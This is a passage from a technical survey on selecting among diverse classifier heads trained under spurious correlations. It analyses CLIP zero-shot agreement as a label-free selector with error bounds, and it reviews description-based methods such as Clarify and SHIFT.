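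For these concepts, the problem seems to be what the models fill in, since human annotators can make the same distinction fairly consistently. But trained annotators may have had worked examples and practice as well as a definition, so their agreement does not prove that the definition alone conveyed the concept. On the other 24%, people agree poorly too. For the originality of a premise, κ is only 0.19, so two people given that phrase will often sort the same examples differently. A user who wants a classifier for originality would probably do better to label some of the inputs on which the heads disagree, because those labels would reflect the user's own idea of originality.

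## Choosing a classifier by its agreement with zero-shot predictions

When a user can describe the intended concept well, zero-shot predictions can replace the user's labels in the active querying of Lee and colleagues. The same algorithm then uses the written description to choose a head. Each prediction takes little compute, so the comparison can cover the whole disagreement set instead of sixteen pictures. The predictions will usually contain more mistakes than a person's labels, and whether that matters depends on which pictures are mislabeled.

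### The procedure

1. Train $N$ heads on the labelled data with a method such as DivDis or ACE.
2. Run the heads on the unlabelled collection $U$ and keep their disagreement set $V$. Write $m$ for the number of inputs in it.
3. Write one text per class that describes the intended concept, such as "a photo of a waterbird" and "a photo of a landbird".
4. Run the vision-language model on $V$ with these texts. Write $z(x)$ for its zero-shot prediction on input $x$.
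5. Compute each head's agreement with the zero-shot predictions,

$$A_i=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{x\in V}\mathbf{1}\left[f_i(x)=z(x)\right],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

6. Choose the head with the highest $A_i$ if it leads the runner-up by at least a margin $\tau$. If it doesn't, abstain and ask a person for labels.

Nobody appears to have published a test of this exact procedure on heads trained under a complete spurious correlation. Neither Lee and colleagues nor Daniels and colleagues used a vision-language model to choose a head. The procedure combines training diverse heads, classifying from descriptions, and comparing models using machine-made labels, which researchers have tested separately. The conditions for a correct choice follow from arithmetic, but whether CLIP meets them on the disagreement set of real heads needs to be tested.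 Fully correlated Waterbirds could help with this, since its makers know the true class of every picture.

The texts in step 3 can also describe the kind of pictures in the collection. Feng, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Domain Adaptation and Generalization in the Era of CLIP*, replaced "a photo of a" with a phrase naming the style, such as clipart or infographic. On DomainNet, a collection of everyday objects in several styles, this raised CLIP's average accuracy from 51.3% to 54.3%. On a second collection, OfficeHome, the gain was only half a point.

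### When the intended head wins

Suppose there are two heads and two classes. The heads disagree on every input in $V$, so the zero-shot prediction matches exactly one of them and $A_1+A_2=1$. Let $f_1$ be the intended head, and suppose first that it follows the intended concept perfectly. Then $A_1$ is the share of $V$ on which the zero-shot prediction is correct. The selector's *conflict accuracy*, $a$, is its accuracy on the disagreement set, judged by the intended concept. As $V$ grows, $A_1$ approaches $a$ and $A_2$ approaches $1-a$, so the procedure eventually chooses the intended head if $a>\tfrac12$ and the wrong head if $a<\tfrac12$.

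Real heads make mistakes. Let $h$ be the intended head's accuracy on $V$. Since the other head is right exactly where this one is wrong, $h$ exceeds one half whenever the intended head is the better of the two. The zero-shot prediction matches $f_1$ when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, the probability of a match is $ah+(1-a)(1-h)$, which rearranges to

$$2A_1-1=(2a-1)(2h-1).$$

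An imperfect head therefore shrinks the lead but doesn't reverse it. With $a=0.8$ and $h=0.9$, the expected agreement is 74%, compared with 80% for a perfect head. If the errors aren't independent, the agreement also depends on which pictures they fall on. A selector that fails mainly on pictures the intended head gets right will agree with that head less often than the formula predicts.

Even with $a$ above one half, a small disagreement set can give the wrong answer by chance. Suppose the $m$ inputs are independent draws and $f_1$ is perfect. The procedure can go wrong only if the observed share of correct predictions is at or below one half, which means that it falls short of its expected value by at least $a-\tfrac12$. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average of independent bounded quantities strays from its expected value, then gives

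$$\Pr(\text{wrong choice})\le\exp\left(-2m\left(a-\tfrac12\right)^2\right).$$

With $a=0.6$, this bound guarantees at most a 5% chance of error for 150 inputs. The same guarantee takes 600 inputs at $a=0.55$ and about 15,000 at $a=0.51$. The bound is loose. With 100 inputs and $a=0.6$, it gives 13.5%, while the exact probability of a tie or a wrong choice is 2.7%.

Independence here refers to how the inputs were gathered. If they are drawn at random from the conflicting cases, the bound holds even when the selector repeatedly makes the same kind of mistake, because $a$ already accounts for those mistakes. The bound does not hold for a thousand frames from one video, which may provide little more evidence than a single frame.

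If $a$ is below one half, the same inequality applies with the heads exchanged, and it limits the chance of a *right* choice to $\exp(-2m(\tfrac12-a)^2)$. If $a=0.4$, the intended head still comes out ahead 14% of the time with 16 inputs and 1.7% of the time with 100. With 1,000 inputs, the bound is about two in a billion. So collecting more unlabelled pictures, the natural response to an uncertain result, makes this selector more likely to choose the wrong head.

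### Overall accuracy can hide the problem

An invented example shows how far overall accuracy can mislead. A user has 1,000 unlabelled images and two perfect heads, one for the intended concept and one for the shortcut. The selector is right on 95% of the 900 images where the heads agree and on 40% of the 100 where they disagree.

| | Images | Selector matches intended head | Selector matches wrong head |
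|---|---|---|---|
| Heads agree | 900 | 855 | 855 |
| Heads conflict | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Total | 1,000 | 895 | 915 |

The selector is correct on 895 of the 1,000 images, an overall accuracy of 89.5%, but it agrees more often with the wrong head than with the intended one. The 900 images on which the heads agree add the same number of matches to both heads' totals, so the selector's 95% accuracy on them doesn't affect the choice. If $r$ is the share of conflicting images and $a$ is the selector's accuracy on them, the intended head's lead over the whole collection is $r(2a-1)$, which here is $0.1\times(-0.2)=-0.02$. A much less accurate classifier could make the right choice. One that is correct on 60% of the ordinary images and 55% of the conflicting ones has an overall accuracy of 59.5%, but it matches the intended head on 595 images and the wrong head on 585.

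The user in this example would have a hard time noticing this. The zero-shot classifier would be about 95% accurate on the labelled training pictures, but that figure has no bearing on the choice because none of those pictures is a conflict. Published benchmark accuracies have a similar weakness because they average over all pictures.

The result depends on how the selector responds to the particular rival feature. In tests by Dreyer and colleagues, CLIP handled accompanying features better than trained classifiers did, but it did significantly worse than they did when misleading text appeared in the picture. This suggests that the agreement procedure is more likely to work on Waterbirds, where the rival feature is a background, than on HappyFaces, where it is a printed word, though the comparison doesn't measure conflict accuracy for any particular pair of heads.

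### Margins, class balance and confidence

The margin $\tau$ protects against an uninformative selector. With 100 conflicts and a required lead of 20 percentage points, a head needs at least 60 matches to be chosen. If the zero-shot predictions are no better than chance on the conflicts ($a=0.5$), one of the two heads reaches 60 only about 6% of the time, and the procedure abstains otherwise. The margin is far less useful when $a=0.4$, because the wrong head then gets 60 or more matches in over half of all samples of 100 conflicts. A clear lead is evidence that the zero-shot predictions follow one head's feature, but that feature may be the shortcut.

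The margin should be measured on the disagreement set. In the invented example, the wrong head leads by 20 points on that set but by only 2 points over the whole collection. With a threshold of 5 points, the same predictions would therefore lead to a choice if the margin were measured on the disagreement set and to an abstention if it were measured on the whole collection.

A selector can also produce a lead simply by favouring one class. In the original Waterbirds training data, the 240 conflicts consist of 56 waterbirds on land and 184 landbirds on water. Imagine an unlabelled collection with the same mix, and a selector that outputs "waterbird" for every picture. It matches the bird head on 56 conflicts and the background head on 184, or 77%, although it has extracted nothing from the pictures. The remedy is to compute agreement separately for the two patterns of disagreement and average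 the results:

$$B_i=\tfrac12\left(A_i^{(0,1)}+A_i^{(1,0)}\right).$$

$A_i^{(0,1)}$ covers only the inputs for which head one outputs class 0 and head two outputs class 1, and $A_i^{(1,0)}$ covers the reverse. We can identify both groups from the heads' outputs, without labels. The constant selector now gives each head a score of exactly one half, and the procedure abstains.

Skewed classes have caused problems for similar selectors. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, a 2026 study of pretrained models for blood-cell images, tested whether the entropy of a model's predictions could be used to choose a model without labels. Entropy picked the best model when the classes were balanced, but failed consistently when the class proportions changed. The study identified no label-free selector shown to be robust to such changes.

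Counting every prediction equally also throws information away, since CLIP gives probabilities. Each input can instead have a weight $w(x)$, so that

$$A_i^{w}=\frac{\sum_{x\in V}w(x)\,\mathbf{1}[f_i(x)=z(x)]}{\sum_{x\in V}w(x)}.$$

If $p$ is the probability of the predicted class, a simple weight for two classes is $w=2p-1$, which is 0 for an even split and 1 for full confidence. Another option is to drop every prediction whose probability is below a cut-off, as Feng and colleagues do when they train on CLIP's own predictions. *Progressive Subset Selection and Cascaded Consistency for Unsupervised Vision-Language Model Adaptation* (2026) uses a related filter. It selects predictions by their confidence margin and keeps the classes balanced, because zero-shot labels can be noisy when the new pictures differ from familiar ones.

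With weights, the intended head wins in the long run if the *weighted* conflict accuracy exceeds one half. This condition is easier to meet if the selector is more confident when it is right, but it can be harder to meet if the shortcut is conspicuous. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that CLIP is right on 60 of 100 conflicts with an average weight of 0.2 and wrong on 40 with an average weight of 0.6. The plain count favours the intended head by 60 to 40, but the weighted count favours the wrong head by 24 to 12. Large lettering across a face could plausibly have this effect. Confidence on ordinary pictures doesn't reveal the problem, for the same reason that accuracy on them doesn't.

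The heads' confidence could also be used as a weight. Active querying already favours inputs on which the two heads assign high probability to opposite answers. Restricting $V$ to such inputs should remove some on which a head has simply made a mistake. This would raise $h$ and increase the lead of whichever head the selector favours.

### Choosing among several heads

Training more heads improves the chance that one of them learns the intended concept. In Lee and colleagues' experiment with four tiled pictures, the best of two heads reached 66.5% accuracy on the house-number tile, and the best of four reached 75.1%. On the clothing tile, accuracy rose from 62.5% to 66.1%. On a two-dimensional toy problem, they trained twenty linear heads, which together spanned the range of straight boundaries consistent with the labels.

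The one-half condition extends to this case by comparing the intended head with each rival in turn. Inputs on which $f_1$ and $f_j$ agree contribute equally to both scores. What remains is the set $V_{1j}$ on which they differ, and with two classes

$$A_1-A_j=\frac{|V_{1j}|}{m}\left(2a_{1j}-1\right),$$

where $a_{1j}$ is the selector's accuracy on $V_{1j}$, again with a perfect intended head. The intended head wins if $a_{1j}$ exceeds one half for every rival $j$. A selector could pass this test against a head that detects backgrounds and fail it against one that detects a bird's size, so a single conflict accuracy for the whole of $V$ is no longer enough.

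Let $\Delta$ be the smallest expected lead of the intended head over any rival. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to each comparison and adding the results gives

$$\Pr(\text{wrong choice})\le(N-1)\exp\left(-\frac{m\Delta^2}{2}\right),$$

which reduces to the earlier bound when $N=2$, because then $\Delta=2a-1$. With four heads and a lead of 0.2, 205 inputs are enough for 95% confidence. With a lead of 0.05 the number rises to 3,276. Among twenty heads with slightly different boundaries, neighbours differ on few inputs and $\Delta$ will be tiny. Confusing two neighbours does little harm, though, since they would give nearly the same answers in use.

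More classes can make the choice easier. The selector must be right on more than half of the conflicts only when there are two classes. With ten, the zero-shot prediction on a conflict may match neither head, so the selector only needs to match the intended head more often than the rival. For example, a selector that is right on only 30% of the conflicts succeeds if it gives the rival's answer on fewer than 30%.

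### Describing the rival feature as well

A user who has looked at the disagreement set can often name the rival feature and write prompts for it too. On Waterbirds, these might be "a photo of a lake or the sea" and "a photo of a forest". CLIP then makes two sets of predictions, one for the bird and one for the background, and the task is to match the two heads with the two descriptions.

Let $a'$ be the accuracy of the background prompts on the disagreement set, judged by the true background. If the bird head goes with the bird prompts and the background head with the background prompts, the two agreement rates add up to $a+a'$. With the heads exchanged, the total is $(1-a)+(1-a')$. The correct match has the higher total if

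$$a+a'>1.$$

This is a weaker requirement than $a>\tfrac12$ whenever CLIP recognises the rival feature reliably. In the 1,000-image example, the prompts for the intended concept matched the wrong head on 60 of the 100 conflicts. Suppose prompts for the rival feature match that head on 90. The correct match then scores $40+90=130$ and the exchanged one $60+10=70$, so the user gets the intended head. Both sets of prompts agree more often with the wrong head, but the rival feature's prompts do so on more conflicts, and the choice of match depends only on that difference.

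The method still fails if the rival prompts are poor. With $a=0.4$ and $a'=0.55$, the sum is below 1, so the match is wrong. For more than two heads, the user writes a description of each suspected feature and takes the one-to-one match with the highest total agreement. This match is an estimate of $\pi$, the unknown permutation in the error measure of Daniels and colleagues.

This depends on CLIP's ability to label an unintended feature from its name, which two studies have tested. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group* (2023) used CLIP to estimate the probability that a training picture belongs to each group. The method needs only the names of the environments, such as the types of background, and it improved worst-group accuracy. *Debiased Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Model without Annotations* (2025) compared several ways of labelling the unintended feature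 while keeping the model, the re-weighting algorithm and its settings fixed. Zero-shot labels from CLIP gave the best worst-group accuracy among the automatic methods, close to the result with true labels. Both studies used the labels to train a classifier and judged them by that classifier's robustness. The results support the idea that $a'$ can be high for features with familiar names, but neither study measured $a'$ on cases where the heads disagree.

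Naming the rival automatically is harder. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) proposes candidate names for shortcuts and tests them. In one complete run, it identified the shortcut on two of five image datasets under a strict rule and on four under a lenient one, which also counted two datasets where it found the background but missed part of the shortcut. On Waterbirds it succeeded under both rules, although only 61% of the names it confirmed were correct. Proposals such as "coastal", "seaside" and "forested" counted as misses even under the lenient rule. Such near misses might well be good enough for matching heads, since "seaside" would probably separate water from land in most pictures.

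### Why train heads at all

Choosing between heads takes much less accuracy than classifying. This is the reason to keep the heads, even though a vision-language model that can classify the disagreement set can also classify everything else and could be deployed directly. With 500 conflicts, a selector with 60% accuracy has less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of choosing the wrong one of two heads. Deployed as a classifier, it would get two in five conflicts wrong. The accuracy of the chosen head also does not depend on how the user chose it. Lee and colleagues say of their own methods that, as long as the best head is selected, the way of selecting it affects only the number of labels needed. Their DivDis heads had an average accuracy of 87.6% on fully correlated Waterbirds, and any selector that finds the same head gets the same accuracy.

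The difference is greatest where CLIP is weak. On the "quickdraw" part of DomainNet, a set of rough sketches, Feng and colleagues measured a zero-shot accuracy of 13.1%, or 17.7% after adding the style to the prompt. A classifier this inaccurate wouldn't be deployed, but it could still be a usable selector if, on inputs where the two heads disagree, it matched the intended head more often than it matched the rival.

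Using zero-shot predictions to choose a head carries a risk that deploying the zero-shot classifier directly does not. Each head follows one feature consistently, so if the zero-shot classifier is right on slightly more than half of the conflicts, the chosen head is right on nearly all of them. If it is right on slightly less than half, the chosen head is right on almost none. In the 1,000-image example, the zero-shot classifier is right on 40 of the conflicts, but it would select the wrong head, which is right on none. That head's overall accuracy is 90%, slightly higher than the zero-shot classifier's 89.5%, so a user who looked only at overall accuracy would not notice the damage. If a user suspects that the zero-shot classifier is right on less than half of the conflicts and cannot check, deploying it directly might be safer than using it to choose a head.

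Another option is to train on the zero-shot predictions. Feng and colleagues trained a small added component on CLIP's more confident predictions, which raised average accuracy from 54.3% to 56.6% on DomainNet and from 80.9% to 84.1% on OfficeHome. Accuracy on rough sketches did not change. The results depended heavily on how much of the model they trained. In a comparison of ways to adapt CLIP without labels for the new pictures, training the small component raised average accuracy from 53.0% to 56.4%, while training the whole model lowered it to 40.8%.

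*Zero-Label Prompt Selection* (2022) compared training and choosing more directly, using a language model called T0 to label text examples. The best of the four arrangements used human-labelled examples for training and machine-labelled ones for choosing among prompts and saved versions of the model. Training on 32 machine-labelled examples did worst, although it still beat T0 without any adaptation. Using more machine-labelled examples for the choice helped only marginally. The bounds above suggest that this is partly because extra examples reduce the sampling error without making the labels more accurate.

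Some evidence counts against choosing a model with imperfect labels. *All models are wrong, some are useful* (2024) used noisy labels to try to pick the best model from each of 18 collections, and the chosen model was always less accurate than the actual best. The gap was 0.96 percentage points at its smallest, 3.49 on ImageNet and 15.93 on RTE, a task about whether one sentence follows from another. *Evaluating Classifiers Without Expert Labels* (2012) found that the quality of machine-made labels correlates strongly with how well they rank classifiers. When candidates are close in accuracy, $\Delta$ is small and a modest number of errors can reorder them. Two heads that learned different features should be easier to rank because they give opposite answers on every conflict. But a wrong choice does more harm, because labels that follow the wrong feature select the worst candidate instead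 of the second best.

### Label-free selection in medical imaging

The closest published work on choosing between models without new labels comes largely from studies of *distribution shift*, in which a model is used on data unlike its training data. Hospitals often face this problem when they adopt a model developed elsewhere. In *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift*, Larrea, Mansilla and Ferrante (2026) ranked six pretrained models for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays. They had labelled X-rays from a source hospital or collection and unlabelled ones from a new setting.

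Their score measures how cleanly a model separates the new X-rays into sick and healthy. The model first gives each new X-ray a probability of pneumonia, and the algorithm sorts the X-rays into bins by that probability. For each bin, the algorithm labels all the X-rays healthy, adds sick examples from the source, trains a simple classifier on the mixture, and measures its AUC on held-out source data. It then does the same with the bin labeled sick and healthy examples added from the source. If the bin contains only healthy patients, the first classifier works well, but the second learns little because it has to separate healthy patients from other healthy patients. A large difference between the two AUCs therefore indicates a pure bin, and a difference near zero indicates a mixed one. The algorithm repeats this 300 times and combines the results across bins into one number per model.

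Larrea and colleagues compared the resulting ranking with the true one using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders. With a small classifier trained on top of each model, the correlation was 0.943 for all three source collections, which for six models means that exactly one neighbouring pair was swapped. Ranking the models by their accuracy on held-out source data gave 1.000, 0.943 and 0.829, so the new score was not clearly better when source labels were plentiful. It was better when labels were scarce, with an average correlation of 0.911 using 100 held-out source examples from one collection, compared with 0.749 for source accuracy. When the models used only text prompts instead of a trained classifier, the score's correlation ranged from 0.714 to 0.943, and source accuracy did better for two of the three collections. These results cover only one disease and one new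 setting, the Spanish collection PadChest.

The result supports label-free selection when the labels make clear what counts as pneumonia and the candidates differ in how well they detect it. Heads trained under a complete spurious correlation instead differ in which concept they detect. Larrea and colleagues' score depends only on the labelled data, the unlabelled inputs and the heads, so on HappyFaces each head would get the same score whether the user wanted it to judge expressions or read words. The agreement procedure can select different heads for these two users because they can write different prompts.

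### Estimating accuracy from agreement between models

Agreement between the candidates themselves is another signal that needs no labels. Saxena, Kim and colleagues, in *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line*, build on a regularity in how models respond to distribution shift. For many kinds of shift, a model's accuracy on familiar data predicts its accuracy on new data through a straight line,

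$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy on new data})=\alpha\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy on familiar data})+\beta,$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the normal distribution function, stretches the scale near 0 and 1. Finding $\alpha$ and $\beta$ directly would require labels for the new data. But the rate at which pairs of models agree often follows a line with the same slope and intercept, and computing agreement requires no labels. The user fits the line to the agreement rates and reads off each model's accuracy on the new data.

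For this to work, the models' errors must be sufficiently independent. Models that share a pretrained base and receive only light further training tend to make the same mistakes, so they agree on new data more than their accuracy warrants. Saxena and colleagues tried to make such models differ by using random starting values for the output layer, changing the order of the training data, or training on different subsets of it. Only the random starting values worked reliably. For classifiers on CLIP features tested on corrupted images, the average relative error of the accuracy estimate was 14.64% with random starting values, 37.01% with reordered data and 35.85% with subsets. On Camelyon17, a collection of tumour images from several hospitals, neither accuracy nor agreement followed a line, so a user can at least tell from the unlabelled data that the method does not apply.

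The line is no use for choosing a head. Both heads are almost perfectly accurate on data like the training data, so the line predicts almost the same accuracy for both on the new data, even if one is right on every conflict and the other on none. However, the finding about shared errors applies here. Agreement with CLIP is strong evidence for a head only if the head and CLIP could easily have disagreed, which is doubtful when the heads use CLIP's image features.

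An outside reference avoids some of these limits. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (2025) points out that methods for choosing a model without labels generally assume that some internal quantity, such as entropy, tracks accuracy. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) instead compares a specialised model with a broadly trained one. Its method, FRAP, combines the two models' predictions into a reference and estimates the specialised model's accuracy from its consistency with that reference. FRAP generally outperformed the methods it was compared with. It is probably the published method closest to the agreement procedure, but a user could not apply it unchanged to two heads, because choosing a head requires the same reference for every candidate. With FRAP, each head would contribute to its own reference and so agree partly with itself, which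 would make the comparison less clear on the examples where the heads conflict.

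## Describing what each classifier has learned and judging the description

The agreement procedure works only if a vision-language model classifies most of the conflicting pictures correctly. If someone first describes what each head responds to, the selector doesn't have to classify pictures. On HappyFaces, the descriptions might be "answers according to the printed word" and "answers according to whether the person is smiling". If the task is to recognise emotions, a language model could choose the smile detector from these descriptions, even if lettering would mislead it in a picture. The user could choose just as easily, without labelling anything.

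### False descriptions and wrong judgments

This approach can go wrong in two ways. A *description error* is a false account of what a classifier responds to. A *judgment error* is a wrong choice based on true descriptions. Suppose that the two descriptions are the right way round with probability $p$ and swapped otherwise, and that the judge prefers the sentence that fits the user's intention with probability $q$. If the errors are independent, the probability of choosing the intended head is

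$$pq+(1-p)(1-q).$$

With $p=q=0.9$, the probability of choosing the intended head is 82%, including one percentage point from cases where the two errors cancel out. If a false description is irrelevant instead of swapped ("responds to blurry pictures"), the judge has to guess, and the probability is $pq+(1-p)/2$, or 86%. Even a perfect judge cannot make up for poor descriptions. If the descriptions are swapped 40% of the time, it chooses the intended head only 60% of the time.

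Whether a description is true depends on the classifier and not on what the user wanted, so it can be tested without labels. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) explains how researchers do this for the internal components of a network. One language model looks at the texts that activate a component most strongly and describes what it responds to. Another model sees only the description and predicts which of some held-out texts will activate the component. The same test could be applied to heads. Let $t_i$ be the description of head $i$ and $R(x,t_i)$ a reader's prediction, from that description, of the head's answer on input $x$. On $m$ inputs from the disagreement set $V$, the description's score is

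$$F_i=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{x\in V}\mathbf{1}\left[R(x,t_i)=f_i(x)\right].$$

The inputs should be new to whoever wrote the description. They should also come from the disagreement set, because swapped descriptions would pass the test wherever the heads agree. Where they disagree, swapped descriptions of two accurate heads would score close to 0. A low score could also mean that the reader misperceived the pictures, so the test does not completely remove the need for a model that sees well.

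For text classifiers, code can check whether a description fits an input. *UNMASK* (2026) gives a language model batches of training texts without their labels and asks for surface patterns that recur but are not logically necessary for the task. For each pattern, the model writes a description, a short justification, and an expression that is true or false for any text. If the description is "contains a question mark", the expression can be used to measure exactly how often a head's answers follow it. Nobody can write such an expression for a visual concept like a smile. The prompt also requires the language model to judge relevance, since it has to leave out patterns that the task requires.

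The judgment has no comparable test, because it is right or wrong only relative to what the user wanted. But the user can check a choice between two sentences by reading them, which is much easier than checking a few hundred zero-shot predictions.

### Descriptions from captions

The simplest way to describe two heads is to look at the pictures on which they disagree. On HappyFaces, one group of these pictures shows smiling faces with the word SAD across them, and the other shows unsmiling faces with the word HAPPY. VisDiff describes the difference between two groups of pictures. A captioning model describes a sample from each group, a language model reads the captions and proposes differences, and CLIP ranks the proposals by how well each phrase separates the groups.

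The output describes the groups, not the heads, and here it would probably mention both the expressions and the words. The training labels can link these two features to the heads. They paired smiles with "happy" and the word SAD with "sad", so a head that labels a smiling face with SAD across it "happy" could be following the smile, but not the word. This reasoning applies only to features that matched the labels in training. If one group happened to contain more outdoor pictures, the captions might mention that too, and a judge could mistake it for something a head had learned.

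A user could instead compare all the pictures that one head calls happy with all those it calls sad, but this works less well when conflicts are rare. Suppose the classes are balanced, the mix rate is 10%, and the head reads the words perfectly. Nine in ten of the faces it calls happy are then smiling, compared with one in ten of those it calls sad. The captions would suggest almost as strongly that the head detects smiles as that it reads words.

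Bias-to-Text, another captioning method, describes a classifier's mistakes. It captions the pictures that the classifier gets wrong, collects the words that recur, and uses CLIP to score how much better each word fits those pictures than the correctly classified ones. The method needs labelled pictures on which the classifier fails, and when a spurious correlation is complete, held-out data from the same source contains almost none. Both methods also depend on what captions usually mention. If a head relies on image sharpness or a faint texture, they would probably describe something more noticeable that happens to occur with it.

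### Descriptions from inside the network

Captions can reveal what accompanies a head's answers, but not whether the head uses it. Other methods examine the network's internal features. Text-to-Concept connects a classifier's features to CLIP's text space. If $g(x)$ is the list of features that the classifier computes for a picture and $u(x)$ is CLIP's embedding of the same picture, the method finds the linear map that minimises

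$$\sum_x\left\|Wg(x)+b-u(x)\right\|^2.$$

Fitting $W$ and $b$ requires pictures but no labels. The cosine similarity between $Wg(x)+b$ and the embedding of a phrase such as "a smiling person" then measures how strongly the classifier's features express that phrase. DivDis heads share their features, so finding a smile among them does not show which head uses it. The user would also have to check which head's outputs rise and fall with the similarity. The method cannot name a feature that CLIP's text space doesn't represent.

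TextSpan describes the *attention heads* in CLIP's image encoder. These are internal components, not candidates like the output heads of DivDis, and each adds a contribution to the image embedding. From a large pool of phrases, TextSpan picks the one that accounts for the most variation in an attention head's contribution, removes that phrase's direction from the contribution, and repeats the process. Some of the lists consist mostly of places, others of colours or shapes. A person who wants to classify birds can judge the place-related attention heads irrelevant and remove their contributions. A later section covers this way of repairing CLIP's own predictions.

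DISC uses a concept bank, a fixed vocabulary with example pictures for each concept. It divides the training data into clusters and treats a concept as spurious if its influence on the predictions varies between them, so it doesn't need a judge. It then mixes pictures of the spurious concepts into the training data to weaken their correlation with the label. This method may not work when a shortcut matches the label on every example, because there might be no cluster in which the shortcut is less predictive.

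Human annotators can write the descriptions and judge them in the same task. In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (2021), annotators examined internal features that two ImageNet classes shared. They saw the three pictures from each class that activated the feature most, said whether the pictures had a pattern in common, described it in a few words, and decided whether it belonged to the object or its surroundings. Five people completed each task, for $0.07 each. Asking whether the pattern belongs to the object is a rough test of relevance. It would catch a lake behind a bird, but it would miss lipstick, which is part of a face but irrelevant to whether the mouth is open.

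### Clarify: correcting a classifier with a phrase

In *Clarify* (2024), Lee, Lam and colleagues, two of whom had also developed DivDis, asked people with no machine learning expertise to describe what a classifier was getting wrong. Their interface shows labelled validation pictures from one class at a time, with those the classifier got right on the left and those it got wrong on the right. The user then completes the sentence "The AI is often wrong on images that have ____ in it."

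CLIP measures the similarity between the phrase and each picture. The interface treats pictures with a similarity above a threshold $\tau$ as containing the feature, displays the two resulting groups, and gives a score from 0 to 1 for how well the phrase separates errors from correct answers. This lets the user distinguish two problems. Sometimes the phrase names the right difference, but CLIP matches it to the wrong pictures. A phrase such as "red square" or "crimson" may then work better than "red". In other cases, CLIP sorts the pictures as the user meant, but the errors fall in both groups, so the phrase doesn't explain them.

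When the user is satisfied, the system sorts the *training* pictures of that class in the same way. Let $D_>$ be the pictures whose similarity to the phrase is above $\tau$, and $D_\le$ the others. The system retrains the last layer of the classifier to minimise

$$\max\left(\mathcal{L}(D_>),\,\mathcal{L}(D_\le)\right),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the average loss on a group. The classifier can no longer do well on the common cases while failing on the rare ones. The method of Sagawa and colleagues rests on the same principle, but it needs a label for the unintended feature on every training picture, whereas Clarify needs only a phrase.

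In the user study, 26 people spent an average of 2.7 minutes on each of two datasets, the original Waterbirds and CelebA. CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs, in which the task was to recognise blond hair and the known shortcut was gender. The table gives accuracies in percent, all with the same CLIP image encoder.

| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
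|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP zero-shot, class names only | 36.6 | 92.2 | 74.0 | 81.9 |
| Ordinary training | 63.4 | 96.0 | 31.1 | 95.4 |
| Ordinary training, balanced classes | 48.6 | 95.2 | 65.8 | 93.4 |
| Clarify, average participant | 69.8 | 84.1 | 83.7 | 93.2 |
| Clarify, best participant | 82.5 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 92.9 |
| Clarify, one of the researchers | 75.7 | 83.8 | 89.1 | 92.1 |
| Method of Sagawa and colleagues, with group labels | 81.3 | 88.1 | 89.2 | 91.8 |

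On CelebA, the average participant's feedback raised worst-group accuracy well above that of any method without group labels and lowered average accuracy only slightly. On Waterbirds, the gain over ordinary training was only 6.4 points, and average accuracy fell by 12 points. Results also varied a lot between participants, with a standard deviation of 9.0 points on Waterbirds. If the results there were roughly normally distributed, about a quarter of the participants did worse than ordinary training.

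These figures are also for each participant's best phrase, as measured by worst-group accuracy. Measuring that requires group labels, which a real user of Clarify would not have. The user could choose a phrase by the score in the interface instead, but might end up with a weaker one.

Many participants found the known shortcuts. For Waterbirds, common phrases were "forest", "trees" and "water". Others named the birds or described the pictures as blurry, and one participant wrote that the pictures had "been generated by ai", which is close to correct because they are composites. For CelebA, many people wrote "men". Participants also noticed that the CelebA classifiers consistently misclassified people with dirty blonde or bleached hair, which was not a known problem. Lee, Lam and colleagues report that some feedback was too general or merely restated the class, and that some users noticed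 only very conspicuous features.

Writing a phrase does not necessarily take less time than labeling examples. Lee, Lam and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people took 4.4 minutes to label 100 handwritten digits carefully. At that rate, the 16 labels that DivDis typically used to choose between two heads would take about 42 seconds, though birds are harder to label than digits. The advantage of a phrase is that it can apply to an entire training set.

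To test the method on a larger scale, the researchers used Clarify themselves on ImageNet. They found 31 features that each split a class into easy and hard pictures. For example, a standard model recognised sliding doors inside buildings but missed every one on a car. Other features were rocky hillsides for bighorn sheep, ponds for terrapins, and tall grass for partridges. Retraining with the 31 phrases raised average accuracy on the hard pictures from 21.1% to 28.7% and lowered overall accuracy by 0.2 points. The researchers wrote the phrases while looking at the validation pictures and measured the improvement on that same set, so the gain on new pictures could be smaller. Some phrases, such as "tea cup" for the class "cup", describe a kind of object rather than a shortcut. Improving accuracy on teacups is useful, but it doesn't require judging which concept the user intended.

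The researchers also ran Bias-to-Text on several of these ImageNet classes. Its top keywords often described the class itself, such as "goat" for the bighorn. The pictures selected with its keywords were also less difficult; accuracy on them was 45.2% before retraining and 44.3% after. Lee, Lam and colleagues mention a more obvious failure, in which an earlier automatic system described a bird classifier's errors with the word "mammoth". They still think automatic keywords could be useful as suggestions for human annotators.

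Clarify would not work the same way under a complete spurious correlation. Like Bias-to-Text, it needs labelled mistakes, which are scarce there. Even with the right phrase, retraining would have little effect, because sorting the waterbirds by "forest" would leave one group empty except for CLIP's errors. The interface could still help a user choose between heads if it showed the two kinds of disagreement side by side instead of right and wrong answers. The user's phrase would then select an existing head, which would require no rare training examples.

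### SHIFT: removing irrelevant components

Marks and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, tested SHIFT (Sparse Human-interpretable Feature Trimming), a method designed for complete spurious correlations. SHIFT edits a single classifier instead of choosing between several. It uses sparse autoencoders, the tool that Dreyer and colleagues applied to CLIP, to split the network's internal activity into components, and finds those that contribute to the classifier's accuracy on the training data. A person then works out what each of these components responds to and decides whether it is relevant to the task. SHIFT switches off the irrelevant ones and can then train the classifier further on the original data.

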